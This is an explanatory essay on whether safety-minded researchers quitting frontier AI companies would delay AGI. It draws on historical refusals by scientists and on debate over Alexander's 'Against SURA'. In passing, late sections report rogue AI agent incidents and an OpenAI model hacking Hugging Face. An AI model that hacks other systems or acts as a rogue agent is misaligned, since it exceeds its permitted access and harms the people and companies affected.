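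Americans whose subjects overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The Soviet arrivals made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced. In a later study, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians tended to move away from the subjects the Soviets entered.

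One likely reason is that universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians, so when a Soviet mathematician took one, an American went without. By the same reasoning, a departure from such a field mostly makes room for someone else. New hires would probably replace departing researchers less fully at frontier AI companies, which are still adding posts and have few candidates for the hardest ones.

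In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran also studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Those who lost strong collaborators did worse, as in the studies of deaths and dismissals. But those who worked in subjects that many people had left faced less competition, which tended to help them. The two effects may partly cancel out across a whole field, even when both are large for individuals.

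### Limits on stem cell funding

Governments can also restrict research without removing the researchers. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only for cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines, but had to keep that work separate from federally funded work.

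*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's founding articles. It compared American scientists with foreign ones, and stem cell research with similar research that the policy did not cover. American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American scientists largely caught up afterward.

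If output was about 37% below its old path for the two and a half years to the end of 2003 and then returned to it, the United States lost roughly eleven months' worth of papers. That is a substantial delay for a rule that banned nothing and left most of the funding in place. Scientists in other countries, such as Britain, kept working, so the delay to the field worldwide was probably much shorter.

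The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite American universities, which could more easily raise private money, and from those whose foreign partners could do work that was hard to fund at home. The restriction therefore changed who did the research even after it had stopped reducing the amount. This may discourage people who want AI research to slow down, because the best-connected scientists adapted first, and in AI those would be the ones at the companies closest to AGI.

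In 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan reported that it had turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. American funding rules may have encouraged the search for such a method, but they can hardly have been the main cause, since the work was led from Japan and objections to using embryos made the method attractive everywhere.

### Differences from AI

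These studies measure the output of different groups, so they disagree less than they seem to. People who had worked with a lost scientist usually did worse for years. A department or a country could also do worse, but a subfield as a whole often did not, because people from elsewhere came in. This suggests that one researcher's withdrawal from AI would be a real loss for their team, a smaller one for the company, and very little for the field. The evidence about the field is the least secure, because it comes mostly from one branch of science.

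Nearly all the evidence is also about small losses. Each star who died was one person, though an important one in a tiny subfield. The German dismissals removed about a seventh of the physicists, and other countries gained some of them. No study covers a field in which most of the leading researchers quit at once and did not continue similar work elsewhere. The newcomers who revived the stars' subfields came from neighbouring subfields, which might also lose people in a large withdrawal.

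These studies cover scientists who died or whom the Nazis dismissed, not scientists who quit because they feared the results of their research. Death does not depend on whether a scientist has such fears, so those who remained in a field held much the same views as before. People who withdraw from AI out of concern are more worried than their colleagues, and none of the studies can show how a field behaves after losing them. Deliberate refusals to do research are the closer comparison, but they are too rare for this kind of statistical analysis.

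A researcher who gives three months' notice and trains a successor is also easier to replace than one who leaves overnight. About half of the 452 stars in the 2019 study died after a long illness, and some may have prepared colleagues to take over. Outsiders still published more papers after both the expected and the sudden deaths. This suggests that preparation doesn't matter very much for a field, but it may matter a lot to a team halfway through a training run.

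Most of the scientists were academics, who largely choose their own subjects, whereas a company can quickly reassign an engineer to a dead colleague's project. Azoulay and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to industrial research. The study of inventors suggests that close colleagues are also harmed in industry, but no comparable study shows whether outsiders would enter the field there.

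Outsiders also need access to equipment. A biologist can often start work on a dead star scientist's topic with an ordinary laboratory and a grant. Someone with a new idea for training frontier models needs computers that only a few companies have. Azoulay and his coauthors expect that insiders are more likely to take over from a star where research requires expensive, specialised equipment. They tested this as well as they could on subfields that rely on large clinical trials and found similar effects, but they had few cases and the results were very uncertain. Existing companies will therefore probably choose the successors of departing AI researchers, which makes a change of method less likely than it was in biology.

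The academic studies also measure changes over years. Coauthors' losses became clear only after three or four years, and outsiders took about five to make up fully for the collaborators' decline. If AGI is three years away, both effects might come too late to matter. But they were slow partly because grants and academic publishing are slow. An AI company's team may feel the loss of a colleague within weeks, and the company may find a replacement within months.

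Papers and patents are also poor measures of progress toward a goal. Suppose researchers publish a hundred papers a year on one route to a vaccine until the scientist leading the work dies. Newcomers then publish 105 papers a year on a different route. The field has grown by the measure used in these studies, and it also seems to have improved if other scientists cite the new papers often. But the vaccine might arrive three years later because the newcomers had to start again, or three years earlier because the old route was a dead end.

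AI has better measures, such as test scores and the amount of computing needed to reach a given score. A researcher could use them to compare companies that lost senior staff with companies that did not. The comparison would be rough, since there are only a few frontier companies, they hire each other's former staff, and people may be more likely to quit when a project is going badly.

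## Have scientists' refusals ever delayed or stopped a dangerous technology?

In a few cases, scientists who feared where their research was leading have refused to do it, kept results secret or agreed to pause. The effect depended on how many of the people able to do the work refused, and on whether the rest could carry on. These cases are probably not a fair sample, since a dangerous idea that scientists quietly dropped may have left no record.

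### Keeping nuclear fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

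In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A bomb might be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei. Only two groups were then running the experiment to find out, one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to hold back their results, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium nuclei releases neutrons.

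Szilard still hoped to keep the number of neutrons per fission secret, and within three weeks he and his friends had won over much of the field. Fermi opposed secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists gave their support, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted by two refugees. They also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and a misleading American press release made them think the news was already out. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published as well.

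Joliot's next paper, on 22 April, reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. Even if it had, it would probably have gained months rather than years, because the discovery of fission was already public and Germany had physicists who could measure neutron emission.

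A secrecy pact fails as soon as one laboratory publishes. If six laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret and decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%. A strike, by contrast, loses only part of its effect when one laboratory keeps working.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted what we now call plutonium. That June, two Berkeley physicists who didn't see the connection to fission published the first step toward plutonium, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, a committee of physicists was censoring the whole subject without government involvement.

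By then German troops were overrunning France, which changed many minds. Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission, so Breit needed agreement only from Americans. He also planned to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit. But the physicists who kept these secrets continued the research, and several of them helped build the bomb. They wanted to stop Germany from getting it first, so their secrecy was meant to redirect the technology more than to delay it.

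### The graphite measurements

One of the findings kept secret in 1940, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, may have mattered a great deal. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption that spring. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to.

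The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany could not have used graphite anyway. Physicists measure absorption as a cross section, and a larger one means that more neutrons are lost. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the graphite made by Siemens, the purest that German industry produced in quantity. Park and colleagues correct this to 7.7, because physicists on both sides used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The figure for pure carbon is about 3.2, so impurities, mostly boron,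 caused more than half of the absorption in the Siemens graphite. The graphite developed for the first American reactor measured about 4.1.

The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a chain reaction was possible only below 7.8. The Siemens graphite was just under this limit, but a reactor made from it would have been impractically large. Germany also had little prospect of making better graphite. The purest graphite comes from petroleum coke, which Germany had stopped receiving from America in January 1940, and steelmakers badly needed the other coke available. The Americans found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest priority in war production.

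Bothe did misread his result. To separate the effect of carbon from that of impurities, he burned some of the graphite and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed. He didn't know that boron escapes during burning, so he attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. The American figure for carbon's absorption, 3.0, would have given him a strong reason to suspect impurities. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, and in February 1942 the German army acknowledged his finding and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

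Park and colleagues explain convincingly why Germany rejected graphite in 1942, but they are less conclusive about the effect of secrecy. Publishing the withheld figure in 1940 would have given German scientists more than a year longer to look for purer materials. That might not have helped them, because the chlorine treatment that can remove boron from graphite dates only from 1947. Withholding the figure therefore probably contributed little to Germany's failure. It may also have misled British and French scientists, who, Weart notes, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

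### Joseph Rotblat and Norbert Wiener

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. He left after it became clear, toward the end of 1944, that Germany had abandoned its own project. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The Americans tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed for Britain.

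Rotblat left so late, and the project was so large, that his departure could hardly have delayed it. He also could not use it to persuade others. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who had also joined because of Germany most often told him they stayed out of curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral qualms at all.

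If everyone who had joined because of Germany had left with him, the project might well have taken several months longer. Japan surrendered in August 1945, so even a short delay could have affected whether the United States used the bomb.

In his open letter *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, acting alone, publicly declined to send a researcher at an aircraft company his wartime paper on controlled missiles. He conceded that the government owned the paper and that the researcher could get it with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* (Strand) reports that he also cancelled a talk at a computing conference because the military was paying for it. The United States still had intercontinental missiles by the end of the 1950s.

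Wiener added that he did not expect to publish any future work that militarists could misuse. This may have hindered missile designers more than his withholding of the old paper did, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows what he would have discovered that they could use.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have been more successful at stopping research together. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed a plan to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a common gut bacterium after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, some of whom had invented the new methods, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance,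 and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

The pause lasted about seven months, and no violation of it came to light. It ended in February 1975, when some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the danger, and that a few should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

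The pause was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories had mastered the methods, their leaders had called for the pause themselves, and they expected to resume work soon. There was also no industry to object, since Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, did not open until 1976.

The rules that followed affected which team won the 1978 race to make human insulin in bacteria, and how. They treated natural human genes as especially risky, so a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech and its partners won by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently. Genentech and its partners may also have preferred this method for technical reasons. Either way, the rules didn't delay bacterial insulin much.

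### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles popularly known as "Star Wars". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 more than 6,500 scientists had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. About 2,800 of the signers were graduate students.

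The refusal to work on SDI was very large, but it was concentrated outside the fields the programme most needed. SDI's chief scientist said that most of the signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an interest in saying so, but engineers, whom it did need, were less keen on the pledge. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists had signed by September 1985, while the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty were interested in SDI contracts.

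The SDI office also reported receiving 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and having enough money to fund a tenth of them. If that is right, nine in ten of the remaining applicants would have had to join the boycott before the office ran short of proposals to fund, though it might have run short of good ones sooner. Many applicants could take the money without thinking of themselves as weapons scientists. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

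The pledge may have had more effect on politicians. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, claims that the campaign convinced many members of Congress that SDI was a bad idea, but he helped organise it and is not a neutral source. Congress did give SDI less money than Reagan wanted, and the government closed the SDI office in 1993 without having built his shield. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and the weapons had never been close to working. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* describes SDI as having become a greatly expanded research programme rather than a weapons system. In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in space, so the project may turn out to have been delayed rather than stopped.

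### Bird flu and mirror life

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Because ferrets catch flu much as people do, many scientists feared that the altered viruses could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments.

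The pause lasted a year because governments took so long to decide on rules. But it did not cover publishing the two teams' existing findings, and both papers were out by June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. Researchers with American funding waited a few weeks longer for the US government's criteria.

After accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding much of this research in October 2014, along with similar work on the SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the restriction in December 2017 and later approved projects by both original teams. The government's pause lasted about three times as long as the scientists' own. It also applied to people who thought the research was worth doing, while the scientists could end their own pause whenever they judged that it had served its purpose. In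 May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, pending a new policy.

Biologists have acted much earlier on mirror life. The molecules of living things can have left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same arrangement. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and it could then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Several had worked toward creating one themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her work on a mirror cell.

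As of 2026 nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, but this is little evidence that the call for restraint has worked, because the scientists who issued it thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away anyway. The restraint still seems to depend mainly on scientists and funders rather than on law. Biologists disagree about how far short of a mirror bacterium research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help produce long-lasting drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

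The call not to build mirror bacteria has a good chance of being heeded for some time. Building one would take years of expensive work by people with rare skills, many of whom oppose it. Companies that want mirror molecules for drugs can make them chemically. A military might still be interested, although a weapon that could also kill its own country's people would be a poor choice.

### Google and Project Maven

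In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. When this became widely known inside the company in 2018, about 4,000 employees, or roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew its contract, which ran until 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

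The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company with few reservations about military work, became the most important of them. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system based on Maven, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's exit may have delayed the project somewhat, but its obvious effect was to shift the work to a more willing company.

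The change at Google did not last either. The company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and Alex Turner resigned over its later agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini. The protesters still kept Google out of this kind of work for several years. Anyone who thinks Google would have imposed stricter limits than Palantir may see its absence as a loss.

### How common restraint is

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, looks beyond scientists' refusals and argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines for strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology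 are weaker than people commonly think.

Her list shows that people don't always pursue a valuable technology as fast as they can. But regulators or public opinion caused most of the restraint on it, so it is little evidence of what scientists achieve by refusing. Restraint in one country can also leave the work to another. France banned fracking in 2011, for example, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

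Human cloning is a better example, because scientists almost everywhere have held back without a worldwide agreement. Few people want to be cloned, though, and no industry depends on it. Military demand is a harder test of restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Grace concedes that countries may have held back on some weapons because the weapons weren't useful.

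Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. This is good evidence that need alone doesn't guarantee rapid progress. But once the war created military demand, the Allies went from treating a handful of patients in 1941 to having enough penicillin for their wounded in Normandy in 1944.

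Her argument is strongest for a technology that would be a disaster for its makers. If superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, building it benefits no one, and economic incentives should lead people to build it only by mistake. But many developers don't believe this, or believe they can avoid the danger. Unlike developers of a mirror bacterium, which has almost no customers when half-finished, they can also make money from every model along the way, because a model well short of superintelligence may have hundreds of millions of customers.

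### Delay, displacement and abandonment

The table compares the main cases by how many capable people refused, who wanted the work done, and whether binding rules followed.

| Refusal | Share of capable people refusing | Demand | Binding rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Most laboratories | Military, just beginning | No | Collapsed within weeks |
| Rotblat, 1944 | One person | Military, very strong | No | No visible delay |
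| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nearly all | Scientific | Yes, for funded research | Short delay, some redirection |
| SDI pledge, 1985 | Many physicists, fewer engineers | Military | No | Others took the money |
| H5N1, 2012 | Most leading laboratories | Scientific | Yes, for funded research | One-year delay, later a longer one |
| Project Maven, 2018 | One company | Military | No | Displacement |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Apparently most | Weak | Few | Too early to tell |

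A real delay seems to require refusal by a high share of the people who can do that particular work. Refusals by more than half of the best physics departments did not leave SDI short of researchers, while a few dozen flu scientists stopped most of their field's work for a year. Strong demand makes it more likely that the remaining researchers can do the job, because it brings in money to hire replacements and gives each remaining group a reason to continue.

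A refusal is easier to sustain when scientists give up little by joining it and when the work is too expensive for many people to defy it. The DNA biologists gave up only several months of certain experiments, and biologists who forgo mirror bacteria can still study mirror molecules. Many DNA experiments need only a modest laboratory, but making a mirror cell would require a large budget.

A broken research pause is easy to detect in academic science, because biologists who defied it would have to leave their results unpublished or admit what they had done. Companies and armies can benefit from research without publishing it, as the Soviet weapons programme did, so a voluntary pause among them would need some other way to check who was still doing the research.

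Rules can extend a refusal to people who never agreed to it, including those who enter the field later. But in the DNA and flu cases, the rules also set out when scientists could start again. So a refusal that leads to rules may make a technology safer rather than end it. In these cases, scientists' refusal alone never ended a technology that armies or companies strongly wanted. Mirror life is the most hopeful case for abandonment, because demand is weak and scientists objected long before anyone could build it.

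AI has strong commercial and military demand, and most of its experts are not refusing to work on it, so resignations by a few people or one company's staff resemble Rotblat's departure or Google's exit from Maven. If nearly all of the few hundred people who can lead a large training run stopped together, the closest precedent would be the DNA pause of 1974, although those biologists had no investors waiting and expected to resume within a year. Training a frontier model takes expensive computing centres that are hard to hide, which would help enforce a rule, but a company can test new ideas on a smaller scale without outsiders noticing.

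## Who runs the field after the safety-minded leave?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who has finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work to support their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and the job would go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague wants George to take the job partly out of alarm at that man's zeal.

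Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity. In his view, each person is specially responsible for what he does, and George can't be expected to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the efficient choice.

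Williams assumes, without questioning the colleague's prediction, that someone else will fill the post, that this person will be more zealous, and that George would do the work more slowly. Real cases need evidence for each assumption, and the one about George's own pace is easy to overlook. If George worked diligently, the weapons would arrive about as soon as with the other man. In AI, nobody suggests that Jacob Coxon trained models slowly while he was at OpenAI and Anthropic. Worried people who stay at frontier companies mostly hope to do good by making the company more careful instead.

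### How departures change the people who remain

When people who share a view leave a group, the group's average view shifts, which is known as a composition effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 worry that AI will cause a catastrophe, and 50 of those 100 leave. The staff shrinks by only 5%, but the worried share falls by almost half, from 10% to 5.3%. If the company then hires 50 equally able but unworried people, there is no lasting delay and the worried share is 5%. If 10% of the new hires are worried, as in the original staff, the share is 5.5%.

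Assuming as before that speed varies with the square root of research labour, and that those 1,000 people were the whole field and AGI were 36 months away, losing 5% of them without replacement would delay AGI by about four weeks. The delay would be about nine days if companies replaced two-thirds of the leavers, and either way the field would have lost half of its worried members.

One participant in an online discussion about quitting guessed that if only some of the researchers worried about AI risk left, AI progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of the risk would fall by 10%. The guess matches a simple case in which a tenth of researchers are worried and a tenth of those leave without being replaced, so the field loses 1% of its people and 10% of its worried people. If AGI were otherwise 36 months away, a 1% slowdown would delay it by about 11 days.

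The same participant also imagined that many worried people had quit years ago. In that scenario, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have happened about a year later, at companies that cared less about safety and disclosed less. But a year is far longer than 11 days, and someone who thinks governments badly needed that year might accept less careful and less open companies in return.

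Because frontier companies are growing fast, hiring can change the mix of views among their staff faster than resignations do. In the example, the worried share falls to 5.3% after half of the worried staff leave, but it recovers to 7.7% if the company then doubles by hiring 1,000 people, 10% of them worried. If instead nobody leaves, but worried people stop applying and only 2% of the new staff are worried, the share falls from 10% to 6%. In a year of such growth, a campaign that persuades people not to join could change the company more than one that persuades half of its worried staff to leave.

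Some researchers stay but refuse certain tasks. An OpenAI researcher in the same discussion describes a personal pledge that rules out improving reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a pledge reduces the labour going into capabilities while keeping a safety-minded researcher at the company. The other participant objected that safety and capabilities overlap so much that people who avoid all capabilities work will have little say in how companies make real systems safe. That seems too strong, since a researcher can study how a training method fails without improving it, but the objection probably holds for some of the most useful safety work.

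### Whether worried staff change company decisions

The composition effect matters only if worried staff influence what their company does. The clearest display of staff power at a frontier company had little to do with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Staff can evidently overrule a board when nearly all of them agree, but a worried tenth of them cannot.

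Smaller groups have a mixed record. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested, but Alex Turner's campaign against the later Pentagon contract failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 letter from frontier-company employees, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. However, the employees addressed their request to the American government and did not ask any company to slow down now, so endorsing the letter required little of the companies.

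They have since gone somewhat further. *AI #197* reports that Anthropic has taken some steps on its own toward the legislation its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants, and that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check its work from within. Worried staff may have helped bring this about, but the executives had other reasons to act, including the discovery that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

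In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that OpenAI broke this commitment. The company disbanded the team in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was one of the team's two leaders. If a founder could not get the computing power his company had publicly promised, an ordinary engineer worried about safety is unlikely to do better.

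Worried staff may even help a company avoid regulation. Samin claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic lobbied against mandatory safety policies while its public talk of safety attracted talented people, much as OpenAI's nonprofit structure once did. Samin is a critic of the company, and a company can lobby against a particular bill for other reasons. But if he is right, these employees give Anthropic their skill and good name and have little control over its politics. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto says many of them would rather be doing anything else but go to work because they think AI will otherwise kill everyone.

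Percentages are also a crude guide to influence. If five of the nine people who decide on launches are worried and one leaves, the worried lose their majority. If only two are worried, one departure changes no vote, although the one who remains may find it harder to object alone. Coxon was new to Anthropic and did not lead a team, so his departure probably changed the company's decisions very little. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, would be a larger loss.

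### When a careful company falls behind

The composition effect also applies to companies. If the most careful one stops, the average frontier company becomes less careful and a rival takes the lead. Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in an earlier essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which says that people concerned about AI safety started the best capabilities companies. He thought that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those that could be shamed, which he then took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon's criticism of two of them is a reminder that a company that was careful when people joined it may not still be careful when it builds AGI.

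Departures that hardly affect the date of AGI can have a large effect on who leads. Suppose a careful company is 36 months from AGI and a careless rival is 43 months away. If a tenth of the careful company's researchers leave and are not replaced, it needs 37.9 months. That adds about 5% to its time to AGI but removes more than a quarter of its seven-month lead. If its lead had been less than 1.9 months, the rival would have reached AGI first.

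### Alexander's "Against SURA"

In October 2026 Alexander argued against stopping alone in a post called "Against SURA". As Alexander defines SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), companies that take the dangers of AI seriously must stop even if others will keep racing. Under SURA, employees who take the dangers seriously should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. A country convinced of the danger should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to continue.

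Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* he explains how the United States and China could enforce one without trusting each other. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and submit to inspections, and the chips would eventually contain software that let either country stop them from running. He compares this to American regulation of medicines such as Xanax. According to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and disagrees with the post, Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen and much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on a fallback called Plan C.

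Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He too is an opponent, so Alexander might put some of it differently:

1. Companies that take the dangers seriously race ahead and make their lead over the others as long as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
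4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

SURA would remove the people and companies this plan depends on. Nobody at the leading company will insist on a pause at the critical moment if the worried employees have already quit, and if the worried companies have shut down, the leading company will be one that never meant to pause.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at over 90%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander's 90% applies to a scenario much better than the one he expects, so it is not a forecast for the companies as they are now.

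### The replies

Mowshowitz concedes that Plan A may fail and that people should prepare for that, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone who was worried followed SURA completely. But he thinks the effect of a few more people quitting is much less clear, because their resignations raise the alarm and make a pause more likely. On balance, he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. Whether they would depends on how strongly resignations influence the public and governments.

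He also doubts that the companies could carry out Plan C. He writes that they might fail even if the technical approach were sound, and that they have no good plan for what to do with a superintelligent AI that obeyed them. And he rejects the argument that it's fine to do an evil thing because someone else would do it anyway. He is close to Williams on this, although he says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences).

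Buterin's main objection to Plan C is that careless companies would follow it in the same way as careful ones. Each believes that powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and trusts itself with it, so each speeds up. He would rather people act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. His objection has some force, because several frontier companies began as a safer alternative to another. If four companies each race because they think they are the most careful, at least three of them are mistaken. But this doesn't show that a company that really is the most careful should stop, unless its stopping would influence the others or it can't tell whether it is the most careful.

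Alexander answered that he does favour bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree to pause. The two sides share a first choice but differ over what a careful person should do before it is available.

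In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, defines the pause in its own terms, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training. A company seven months ahead that paused for two months would lose at most two months of its lead. It would also keep its worried employees, so the composition effect would not arise.

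Irving's proposal requires the company to judge whether its rivals are really responding, and the company would be under pressure to decide early that they were not. He argues that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, so he disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause first.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* goes further and proposes that a careful company close and devote all its resources to safety. It argues that researchers can do much useful work on existing models and make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. But a frontier company gets most of its resources from customers and investors who want better models, so it would have far less to spend soon after closing, and its former customers would pay its rivals instead.

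### How long the lead is, and what a company would do with it

The argument for staying depends on the careful company having a useful lead over the careless ones. Habryka's figure of six to twelve months is reasonable if the careless developer is Chinese, since American models are on average seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But the nearest rival may be another American company. *AI #197* reports still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 after trying GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems far ahead. If only one of them is careful, it may be just weeks ahead of the other, or behind it.

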